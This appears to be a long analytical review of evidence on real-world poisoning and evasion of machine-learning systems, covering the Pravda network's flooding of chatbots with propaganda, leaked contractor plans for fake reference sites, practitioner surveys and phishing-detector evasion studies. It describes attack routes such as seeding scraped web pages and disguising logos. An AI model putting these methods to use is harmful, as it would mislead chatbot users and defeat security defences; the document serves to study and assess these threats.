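Pravda is a network of websites that spreads pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, reports that VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024 and described over 190 sites. In 2024 the network published 3.6 million articles, or about 10,000 a day.

The network copies its articles from other sources. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that its sites collect content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, among others. On the German site, which the broadcaster NDR analysed, 80% of the sources were Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Copying and automatic translation cost very little per article. The work takes web publishing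 skills, and a group of Russian exiles quoted by Centrum.cz identifies the network's founder as a man who started out in web development and search-engine optimization.

The evidence that Pravda is aimed at chatbots is mostly indirect. Few people read the sites, and some get only about 1,000 visitors a month, according to the German broadcaster DW, compared with 14.4 million for the website of the state channel RT. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by pushing Russian narratives. He stated the intent directly, but his remark isn't evidence that he speaks for the people who run Pravda.

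The research group that coined the term "LLM grooming" for such flooding was more careful. Its article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers to a "potential intent". Low readership also has a more mundane explanation. Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and 3.6 million articles look impressive to funders even if few people read them.

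### Training data or search results

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Moscow-based Pravda network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated such claims 33% of the time. They wrote in their published summary that Pravda was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data".

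A day later, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the articles had entered the bots' training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* makes the same claim, citing NewsGuard. But an audit of answers can't establish this, because a chatbot that finds an article through search can give the same answer as one trained on it.

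Some Pravda text has very likely entered some training sets, since developers collect enormous numbers of web pages. How much of it remains after filtering is unclear. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages before training, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes, and most Pravda articles are copies, though translations would be harder for a duplicate filter to catch. Even if every article remained, 3.6 million articles would be only 0.12% of a collection of three billion pages. The paper on gradient matching showed that an attack can work with a smaller share for images, but nobody optimized the Pravda articles to affect a model.

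TildeOpen's developers removed Pravda's domains from their training data in case the text affected their model. The precaution was reasonable, but it doesn't show that the text had changed anyone else's model.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, instead attribute chatbots' use of Pravda articles to data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. When a user asks about such a topic, a chatbot that searches the web sometimes finds a Pravda article, though its model may never have trained on any.

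On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 14 were replies to NewsGuard's own questions, 20 were replies to questions about obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories, and none were replies to the three questions about widely debunked claims.

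Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. These objections partly explain the gap between 33% and 5%, but the two audits also tested different sets of chatbots.

Their argument against training as the cause is weaker than their argument for search. They reason that if grooming had worked, references to Pravda would turn up across all kinds of questions. But training could also affect a model most on obscure subjects, where it has seen little else. Links also mostly show what a chatbot found in a search. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim backed it with a Pravda link. The other 17 must have drawn on something else, possibly another website, the training data or the chatbot's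 own invention.

Almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, which favours search as the explanation. Microsoft had adopted OpenAI's GPT-4o for Copilot the year before, and the ChatGPT version in the test also ran on GPT-4o. If the two products still shared a model, the difference in citations probably came from how they searched.

Later audits are larger and point to the same mechanism. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-affiliated centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. The figures cover all such sources, not only Pravda, and an assistant can cite a source to dispute it. The researchers found no increase before the election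 and attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve information.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the disinformation monitor GDI, examined a worst case for chatbots, using topics chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. About 70% of the answers, 128 each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, repeated disputed or untrue claims from Kremlin-directed or pro-Kremlin sites. That rate is much higher than 5%, and the problem evidently persists in newer models. NDR's journalists got a milder result with the German site, which the chatbots named as a source in only two of 30 queries.

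Web traffic provides some independent support. Nearly 10% of click-throughs to News Pravda between October and December 2025 came from Claude, according to 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*. People can click only links that the chatbot gives them, and chatbots normally get links from searches.

These findings don't measure how many people see such answers. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month in the European Union. The estimate depends on a series of assumptions, starting with surveys of how many people use chatbots for news and ending with the share of answers that Russian material influences. The audits differ on that share, and using 5% instead of 33% would reduce any such estimate by about 85%.

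Chatbots have been shown to retrieve and sometimes repeat Pravda material, but there is not yet proof that it has poisoned a model during training. An auditor could learn more by asking the chatbots the same questions with web search switched off. A developer could go further by training two models, one with the Pravda pages and one without, and comparing them.

Pravda content could also enter training data indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited Pravda sites. Developers train on Wikipedia and tend to trust it, so a claim could get through even if a developer blocks every Pravda domain. DFRLab raises this as a possibility and doesn't claim to have traced a false answer to it.

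GDI suggests that chatbots exclude a regularly updated list of sites from their searches, which would help only against poisoning that works through retrieval.

### Contractors and protesters

Some contractors are paid to seed web pages. One of them, Russia's Social Design Agency, is under American, British and EU sanctions for its influence operations. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarizes the agency's leaked plans, which Bloomberg had reported. They include imitation Wikipedias that rank well in search engines, fake think tanks, and reference sites built for developers to scrape into their training data. One proposal was for a Wikipedia-style site that would spread invented criminal allegations against Armenia's prime minister before the country's June elections. An operation aimed at Germany involved more than 200,000 web pages and monthly quotas for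 influencing AI systems.

These plans are stronger evidence of intent than anything about Pravda, because they name AI systems as a target. They are weak evidence of effect, because a contractor with a quota will count pages whether or not any chatbot uses them. The plans cover both search results and training data, since a page that ranks well can turn up in a chatbot's search and a page built for scraping can end up in a training set. They don't show what a private company would pay for similar work, or what it would get in return.

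Another of Lautman's examples shows how easy it is to mistake an ordinary data flaw for an attack. A software engineer asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for maps of Ukraine, and all three coloured occupied Crimea as Russian. According to the engineer's research, one reason is that Natural Earth, a widely used map database, lists Crimea under Russian sovereignty. Lautman writes that none of this was an accident, but she offers no evidence that someone planted the entry. A database that assigns territory to whoever controls it would produce the same maps without any attacker.

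The other deliberate campaign comes from people who want AI models to get worse. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a loose movement that encourages people to publish misleading or corrupted material in the hope that future models will train on it. Some want to flood the internet with false AI-generated text, and artists use a tool called Nightshade to subtly alter images before posting them online.

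Anyone with a website can take part at almost no cost, and writing false text requires no knowledge of the models. The protesters plainly aim to corrupt training. TechRadar reports no model that has become measurably worse, and notes that AI companies filter and review their data before training. Protesters who announce what they are doing also make the filtering easier.

### The cases compared

The last column gives the kind of manipulation that the evidence supports.

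| Case | Way in | What the attacker knew | Likely cost | Effect | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Public messages on Twitter | How Tay replied | Free accounts, a few hours | Offensive tweets; Microsoft withdrew Tay | Strong on the output, poor on the cause | Unclear |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | "Not spam" reports | That the filter learns from reports | Many accounts | None published | First-hand, from Google | Training-time attempt |
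| Tests by a German magazine and Dr.Web | Harmless files sent to VirusTotal or a test laboratory | That companies copy verdicts | Very low | Up to 14 companies flagged harmless files | Accounts from interested companies | Unclear |
| Alleged Kaspersky campaign | Doctored files sent to VirusTotal | A good deal, from reverse engineering | Weeks or months of expert work | Alleged damage to customers' files | Two anonymous sources; the company denies it | Unclear |
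| Ransomware variants, 2020 | Mass uploads to a virus-sharing platform | Nothing beyond how to upload | An existing tool | Products flagged files that wouldn't run | McAfee's investigation; motive unknown | Unclear |
| Pravda network | Open websites | How web publishing and search work | Low per article | Chatbots cite and sometimes repeat the articles | Several audits, with very different rates | Retrieval-time; training unproven |
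| Social Design Agency | Fake reference sites | How search and scraping work | A paid contractor's staff | None shown | Leaked plans, reported second-hand | Unclear |
| "Poison AI" movement | Open websites | That developers scrape the web | Almost nothing | None shown | Press description | Training-time attempt |

All of these attackers used a channel that was open to outsiders, so none had to break into a company or work for one, as a dishonest data labeller would. Most relied on volume. Apart from the alleged Kaspersky campaign, they seem to have known very little about the model they hoped to influence, and none of the accounts mentions gradients or a surrogate model. This supports the complaint that researchers assume attackers know more than they do.

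This evidence supports the complaint about data much less, because none of these accounts gives the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, even for Gmail, where Google presumably knows it. A large number of reports or articles can still be a tiny fraction of what a big company trains on.

The cases are also a biased sample, because defenders notice attacks by their volume. McAfee investigated after reports of one ransomware family rose suddenly, and Google could see the surges of false reports. A few dozen clean-label images, each correctly labeled but invisibly altered, would produce no surge. The absence of clean-label attacks from these cases is some evidence that they are rare, but defenders who look for surges would probably have missed them.

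## What practitioners report about access and attacks

Companies seldom disclose attacks on their own models, and the published incidents don't show how often people who build models encounter poisoning or how much of their training data an outsider could reach. Researchers have therefore asked about both in interviews and anonymous questionnaires. The answers about access are fairly informative, but the share of respondents who report an attack ranges from 1.4% in one survey to 26% in another. Much of that difference probably comes from how the researchers worded the question.

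### What organizations fear

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all from Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). They spoke to the developer in charge of machine learning models and the person responsible for security at each one, though sometimes one person did both jobs. Eighteen of the organizations had more than 1,000 employees, ten were cybersecurity companies, and none were startups. Most had their headquarters in the United States or Europe.

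The interviewers listed several attacks and asked each organization which one would affect it most. Ten picked poisoning, six picked model stealing (copying a model by querying it), four picked a backdoored model and two picked adversarial examples. Each organization could pick only one attack, though the published counts across the full list add up to 29. Cinà and colleagues cite similar survey evidence when they call poisoning the largest concern for industry.

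But the organizations were asked which attack would hurt them most, and they could answer without having seen one. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so most were choosing from a list they had just heard explained. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning ranked first partly because of Tay's fame. One financial company said it worried about inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay". Since nobody has shown that Tay's training caused its tweets, some of this concern may be about failures other than poisoning. A security analyst at another organization named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

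Hyrum Anderson's figure that almost 90% of organizations were not equipped to protect their models probably comes from the same interviews. The paper gives the number as 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of the 25 that answered in another.

Poisoning also came first in a larger survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Before naming any attack, the researchers asked for the most pressing security challenges in the respondents' work with AI. Respondents mentioned poisoning seven times and ordinary computer security 35 times. The researchers then described several attacks and asked how relevant each was. Poisoning got the highest average rating, but it was always first on the list, and the researchers suspect that respondents tired as they went on.

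One of the described attacks, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training, was made up. Respondents rated it far lower on average than the real attacks, so as a group they could tell the difference. Some still reported high concern about it, which is a reason to be careful with any survey that presents a list of threats.

Respondents who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders couldn't access their data (14 replies). Eight doubted that anyone would be motivated to try, and five relied on people who check the data.

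### The attacks respondents described

Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents whether they had already experienced "a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems". Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said yes. This is easily mistaken for the rate of attacks on machine learning, and it is much too high for that, as the respondents' own descriptions of their worst incident show:

| Description of the worst incident | Respondents |
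|---|---|
| No text, or too vague to classify | 9 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Ordinary computer crime, such as hijacking machines to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |

Two of the three evasion reports concerned self-driving vehicles, and the people who wrote them doubted that the errors were deliberate. The third was the only clear case of evasion: job seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. Another two reports, from 1.4% of the sample, described poisoning.

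One of the poisoning reports mentions only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". In the other, employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort", which harmed the models. Deliberately false labels are the crudest kind of poisoning, whereas stalling only delays the training set or makes it smaller.

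These labellers didn't need to know anything about the model to mislabel images. The report doesn't give the number of labels they falsified, but people who label a dataset for a living have access to much of it. The case therefore supports the critics' complaint about knowledge but weakens their complaint about data, at least where a company outsources its labelling. The usual assumption behind clean-label poisons is that the labeller is honest, but here the labellers were the attackers, so they had no need to change the pixels invisibly.

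The true rate could be higher than 1.4%. Of the 24 respondents who had experienced a circumvention, 17 had experienced more than one, and eight of those more than four, but each described only the most severe. The count would therefore leave out a poisoning attack if the same respondent had also experienced a more damaging data breach. Up to 35 of the 139 respondents were academics with no industry experience, who had little opportunity to encounter an attacker. Any attacks that respondents failed to notice would also be missing.

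The rate could also be lower. The researchers recruited partly in an online community for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, whose members presumably think about the subject more than most. Nine people they approached declined because they knew too little, had no exposure to the topic or found it irrelevant to their work. Even in a random sample, two cases among 139 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%.

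Some respondents mentioned other encounters when they explained their ratings, and these show how hard it is to classify an incident. One had seen poisoning by hired testers in a penetration test. Another described "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a single family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The respondent blamed a badly configured filter, but someone who knew the system less well might well have reported an attack.

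### A vendor's figure of 26%

The much higher figure comes from IO (formerly ISMS.online), which sells software for managing security and compliance. IO commissioned the polling firm Censuswide to survey 3,001 information security workers, 2,000 in the United Kingdom and 1,001 in the United States. Muncaster (2025) writes in *The state of information security report 2025* that 26% had experienced "AI data poisoning" in the past 12 months. In its press release, IO (2025) turned this into "One in Four Organizations Fall Victim to AI Data Poisoning", and Infosecurity Magazine repeated the claim in *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*.

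Poisoning was one of the answers to the poll's question about what types of security incident, if any, the business had experienced. The question as printed doesn't define it. Sims gives the usual definition in *One-in-four organisations falling victim to AI data poisoning*, but a respondent could have had something looser in mind, such as false entries in a customer database or a chatbot that quoted a misleading web page. In the 2022 survey, 24 people answered yes, but researchers found only two cases of poisoning when they asked for details. IO published no such details.

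A business that only buys AI software has no training data of its own for an attacker to corrupt. Muncaster links the attacks to a trend for "homegrown LLM-powered systems" but doesn't say how many of the businesses had built one. The closest figure is the 79% that had adopted new technologies such as AI in the past year, but that question also covered blockchain.

Other answers in the poll are hard to believe. 71% of respondents said their business had been fined over data protection in the past year, and 30% put the total above £250,000. In the previous year's poll, 0% said they had avoided a fine. Between the two polls, authentication breaches rose from 2% to 20%, and the share of respondents who named "tech sprawl" as a challenge rose from 1% to 35%. The earlier poll included Australia, but the change of countries can hardly explain such large jumps. They might be due to changes in the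 wording or the answer options, or to respondents answering carelessly.

The published results don't show what the 26% of respondents who reported poisoning had seen. Until somebody asks them which model was affected and how they noticed, the figure is poor evidence of how common poisoning is. IO also has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, though that alone wouldn't make this one wrong.

### Who can reach the training data

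Practitioners are more reliable when they describe their own systems. Grosse and colleagues, who complain that research assumes too much in the attacker's favour, base this on a survey that asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 how one of their AI projects worked. The questionnaire was anonymous, and 201 people completed it. The researchers excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. They did not require a background in security, so this sample should lean less towards people worried about attacks. About three quarters of the companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America, so the sample leans towards those regions.

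Of the respondents, 71.6% said third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% (about 18 people) said the data was publicly accessible. Only 4.7% (about 13 people) also let outsiders submit inputs to the finished model, which a backdoor attacker needs to do.

These percentages are a poor measure of exposure to poisoning, because "accessible" can mean that outsiders can read the data or that they can change it, and poisoning requires changing it. A hospital might publish a dataset that anyone can download but nobody can edit. Conversely, an engineer who works on a spam filter could truthfully answer that outsiders have no access to the training data, even though spammers add to it every day by filing false reports. The questionnaire also offered the answer "under access control", and the paper doesn't explain how those answers were counted.

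Respondents also reported what share of their training data came from public sources such as the internet. Among those whose training data was inaccessible, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources. An outsider can't access such a company's own copy but may be able to alter the source before the company collects the data. The questionnaire didn't cover who labels the data, so it could have missed sabotage like that of 2022.

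Almost half of the survey's respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a pretrained model from a third party, meaning they trained it further on their own data. This makes the assumption behind feature collision more plausible, though the survey doesn't show how many respondents leave the downloaded layers unchanged. An attacker could also tamper with the third-party model itself, without touching the company's data.

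### The budgets in the papers

Grosse and colleagues compared the poison budgets assumed in research, as recorded by Cinà and colleagues, with practitioners' answers about public data. Of the respondents, 20.7% did not answer this question.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that alter this much | Backdoor papers that alter this much | Practitioners who take this much from public sources |
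|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% |

The one paper in the "under 10%" row was added to the 16 poisoning papers from the earlier survey. Most of the papers fall in the 10–30% row but few practitioners do, so Grosse and colleagues conclude that many papers study settings that are rare in practice.

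The comparison is weaker than it looks because a company that takes 60% of its data from public sources is also exposed to an attack that needs only 20%. The relevant figure is how many companies reach or exceed a given share. Grosse and colleagues make this correction for an attack that needs 5% of the data, and find that it could apply to 40.6% of respondents. The low number in the 10–30% row may also be partly an accident of the questionnaire, which offered "10%–15%" and "25%–50%" but no option for someone with 20% public data.

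A larger error runs in the other direction, because the share of data from public sources is only an upper limit on what an attacker could alter. If a company trains on a million images and takes half of them from the web, an attacker who runs a site with 500 of those images controls 0.05% of the training set. Attackers can reach more of the web than their own sites, but not half of it, and very few outsiders could alter even 10% of such a dataset. The complaint that papers assume attackers control too much data is therefore probably right for large web collections, though the survey doesn't establish it.

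An attacker can more easily poison 10% of a small dataset. Many respondents trained on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, and 10% of 1,000 is only 100. A customer who uploads many files, or a labeller with a grudge, could poison that many.

Grosse and colleagues define poisoning as an attack that lowers accuracy, so their 16 poisoning papers are on availability attacks, which naturally need more data. They classify targeted attacks, including the gradient matching of *Witches' Brew*, as "triggerless backdoors", which account for ten of their 32 backdoor papers. *Witches' Brew* altered 1% of the training images or less. The "13 of 16" figure is not evidence that optimized clean-label attacks need unrealistic amounts of data, because the count leaves those attacks out.

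Nearly all the counted papers deal with images. More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of only 10 to 1,000 features, such as the columns of a table, while even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. A computed change is harder to hide among 20 columns than among thousands of pixels, so results on images may not apply to the data many companies use.

### Access and knowledge

The survey provides much less evidence on the other complaint, that researchers assume attackers know too much, but it did cover what outsiders can access. Of the respondents, 75.5% said that outsiders could not access their model's parameters, and 7.7% said that the model was publicly available. Only 1.8%, about five people, gave outsiders access to the training data and the model as well as its inputs and outputs. Few respondents' systems would therefore give an attacker the white-box access that many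 papers assume.

Practitioners' reports don't show how much a determined outsider could work out with a surrogate model. If a company fine-tunes somebody else's model, an attacker may even be able to download the same starting model. The reports also can't show whether people who want to poison a model have the skill or patience to compute optimized poison, because nobody surveyed the attackers.

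Grosse and colleagues examined six kinds of attack (poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing and two that extract information about the training data) and found that all six remain applicable, because for each, some respondents' systems gave outsiders the necessary access. They argue that even if only a few companies match a paper's exact assumptions, those companies' systems still have to be defended. They ask researchers to concentrate on attacks that need less than 10% of the training data.

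A handful of exposed systems is enough to make an attack "applicable" in this sense. Meeting that standard is good evidence that the attacks are possible in practice, but weak evidence against the view that hardly anyone attempts them. Grosse and colleagues plausibly suggest that limited access may help explain why researchers have found so few incidents. Their 2023 questionnaire repeated the previous year's question about circumventions. The answers could have shown whether companies with more open data suffer more attacks, but the paper doesn't report them.

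## Studies of attackers' methods in the field

Surveys depend on what defenders noticed and remembered. A few researchers have instead examined what attackers leave behind, such as phishing pages, or have watched people attack working detectors. The fullest study is the 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar. Its authors came from two universities and three companies, including Meta, so they could describe systems that outsiders seldom see. Almost everywhere they looked, they found methods that took little effort. But their case studies all concern evasion, and only some of their reasoning applies to poisoning.

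### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it for "evasion" and got two results, then for "adversarial machine learning" and got six. In their slides, they add that they found no evidence of an incident in which an attacker used adversarial examples or gradients.

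A keyword search finds only reports that use the researchers' terms, so it could miss a journalist's account of spammers fooling a filter. The paper also gives no count for "poisoning".

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, compiled 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and newly collected ones. Many resulted from lapses in ordinary security and privacy practice. The researchers thought access control might offer some protection against direct attacks on the AI, which agrees with Anderson's experience at Microsoft. They also complained that published incidents omit too much about the company and the application for anyone to study the attackers' motives properly.

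Thirty-two incidents are too few to rule out a rare method. If one attack in twenty used optimized poisoning, a random sample of 32 would have a 19% chance of containing none, and the incidents that reach a database are hardly a random sample.

The 2026 version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, compares nine databases as they stood in July 2026. The largest, run by the OECD, has more than 16,600 entries but covers AI incidents of every kind. MITRE, an American research organization, has collected 31 case studies. Most of the databases rely on media articles rather than reports from the companies concerned. Journalists can report a chatbot's offensive tweets but are unlikely to hear that a fraud detector misjudged one account.

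This may improve as laws such as the EU's AI Act oblige developers to report serious incidents. Even then, Bieringer and colleagues' proposed definition of an incident includes only events that lead to harm, such as injury or property damage. A company that caught false reports before training on them would have no incident to submit, so a database of incidents would provide little evidence of how often attackers try.

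*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE's collection, and discounts some of them. One reason is that academics carried out the attack without malice, sometimes against a production system. Another is that the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

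Apruzzese and colleagues got better evidence from an unnamed cybersecurity company. The company's detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Several image classifiers examine each page, for example to identify the logo or find a login form. The system combines their results into a score that determines whether it blocks the page. If the score is inconclusive, the system sends the page to a human analyst.

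The researchers selected the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector had given uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of about 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 possible adversarial examples.

The other 4,500 pages looked unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo or used a new background. Ordinary website changes therefore confused the detector about 45 times as often as apparent trickery did.

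The 100 candidates contained these tactics:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so many pages combined several tactics. Blurring and stretching work because they stop software from reading the text in an image. Without a logo, a logo detector has no brand to compare with the web address. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, and none of them requires computing gradients.

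A computed change and an educated guess can look alike, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the only sure way to tell them apart is to ask the attacker. On the last content slide of their talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The method also made computed attacks hard to find. The researchers judged screenshots by eye, but people usually can't see a computed perturbation. They also looked only at pages that had left the detector uncertain. A fully successful attack would make the detector confident that the page was legitimate, so the page would never reach an analyst. The study is good evidence that phishers use crude tactics that confuse a commercial detector, but much weaker evidence that they use nothing else.

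Crude tactics also have a drawback, because a phishing page must fool a person as well as a detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this on 470 people. Half saw seven legitimate pages and eight ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw seven legitimate pages, four phishing pages that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, and four real ones from the collection of 100.

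Participants recognized the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. They knew the test was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than people are at home. The researchers' own alterations were better at deceiving them. Typos made a page easier to recognize, but adding small images at the bottom, using a background picture or making the password visible did not.

A phisher could therefore benefit from subtler changes, but wouldn't need gradients to find them. The researchers' changes were also simple, and their detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees with no gradient for an attacker to use.

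### Facebook's layered defences

Research on spam often assumes a single classifier that reads a post, blocks or allows it, and lets the sender see the result at once. The account of Facebook in the 2023 paper describes four layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots. It stops an attacker who tries to learn about the system by sending it thousands of test posts in a short time.
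2. The access layer checks whether an account or permission is genuine, since most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour that ordinary users don't show, such as unusually fast posting.
4. The application layer examines the content. The deep-learning models that researchers usually attack do most of their work here.

A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer of defense was responsible. Facebook might ban the user, remove the post, demand a CAPTCHA, or wait, and the same post can get different responses at different times. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if its ordinary users may not know whether, when, or why it has acted.

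One spam post earns very little, so a spammer has to send many, and the first three layers are good at detecting this. A spammer who posted rarely and imitated an ordinary user would be harder to catch. The researchers expect few such spammers, because the effort is high and each post still earns little, and they consider it acceptable for the activity layer to miss them.

This argument about what a rational spammer would do is plausible, and it comes from people who know the system. But the paper doesn't report how many attacks each layer stops or what methods the spammers use, so the case study is more informative about the obstacles spammers face than about the spammers themselves.

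In a Twitter discussion in July 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if somebody used them "at scale". Battista Biggio, who had worked on the early SVM poisoning attack, replied that his team had never tried to get past a complete antivirus product and only wanted to show that some designs were much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues thought both had a point, because Berlin was thinking of mass attacks and researchers tend to study subtle ones.

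### Two evasion contests

Contests give researchers details that real attackers never provide, such as the date of every submission. In a 2021 contest, security practitioners asked contestants to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that each page looked the same in a browser but all seven detectors gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. Contestants could see these probabilities but not the detectors. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions, and the organizers ranked them by how few queries they had sent.

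| Place | Queries | First and last submission | Team and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Days 31 and 42 | Two Kaspersky scientists, using expertise in web pages |
| 2 | 343 | Days 31 and 41 | Method unpublished |
| 3 | 608 | Days 5 and 12 | One person, using expertise in web pages |
| 4 | 9,982 | Days 17 and 42 | Probably automated |

A final submission of all ten pages takes 70 queries, so the winners used only 250 others. Their attack used the fewest queries, but two people had up to 42 days for it, or 84 person-days, while the third-placed contestant needed at most 12 person-days. Many research papers count only queries, which would not show this difference.

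The ranking also depended on the rules. The winners said they first considered training a copy of the detectors on the detectors' answers, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea after seeing how few queries the leader had used. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of this account because the team first submitted ten days before the leader reached that score. Still, they think the winners might have chosen the automated approach if there had been no public ranking.

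The contest shows that people who understand web pages can evade a detector without gradients, but not that criminals would prefer to work this way. The fourth team also evaded every detector, probably with much less human effort, and criminals, unlike contestants, aren't ranked by how many queries they make. Against a system like Facebook's, however, the automation layer might have stopped that team early.

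Entrants in a 2020 contest received 50 malicious programs and had to get them past several detectors while keeping the programs working. The winning team hid each program inside another one, and all 50 evaded every detector. One of those detectors had won the defence half of the contest. It stopped 77% of the malware that entrants submitted and included a layer designed to defend against attackers who queried it repeatedly.

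### What the research covers

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against such attacks. Of these, 63% ran tests on images, and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusions. About a fifth tested a system or model in real use, and none of those systems was invisible in the sense above.

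Only three papers gave a cost in money. One listed the prices of projectors for fooling a camera, starting at a few hundred dollars. The other two calculated the fees for querying a commercial model, which came to a few dollars. None included the attacker's time.

Of the three papers, one studied evasion and two studied model stealing, so none of the 88 papers estimates how much money a poisoning attack costs, whether crude or optimized.

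According to the review's table of papers, 18 of the 88 dealt mainly with poisoning: four in 2019, three in 2020 and 11 in 2021. The researchers suspect that the increase followed the Microsoft interviews, in which companies named poisoning as their main worry.

Twelve of the 18 papers proposed attacks, and the table records the weakest attacker that each paper considered. Only three papers gave that attacker full access to the training data, while five gave partial access. This suggests that recent security papers assume attackers know less about the training data than critics claim. But the review leaves out machine learning conferences, and its 88 papers do not include the original ones on feature collision and gradient matching.

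### Which findings apply to poisoning

Lack of access to models hinders poisoning as much as evasion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical because outsiders can't obtain the model's gradients, query the detector, or freely change the features of network traffic, which depend on one another.

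The first two reasons apply fully to poisoning, since an attacker who optimizes the poison needs to know about the victim's training as well as the model. Whether the third applies depends on the data. A spammer can put any words in an email, but someone who poisons network traffic has to produce traffic that could really occur. The paper's 2026 remark that nobody has evidence of a real attacker using gradients in this field cites Apruzzese and colleagues, so it doesn't show that anyone has searched again.

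Layered defences also affect poisoners, though probably not equally. False reports and uploads come from accounts, so a company can apply the same checks on automation, access and activity to those accounts. These checks work against large volumes of activity, so they would hinder somebody who files 10,000 false reports much more than somebody who uploads 50 altered pictures.

The economic argument is weaker for poisoning than for spam. One spam post earns very little, but one successful poisoning could let thousands of later messages through, so a patient attacker who submits little and imitates an ordinary user might get a good return.

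The claim that crude methods are good enough is the least applicable to poisoning. The phishing pages visibly confused a commercial detector, and the contestants evaded theirs completely. Most publicly recorded cases of crude poisoning are attempts without any measured effect. Attackers have less reason to settle for a crude method if they can't tell that it works.

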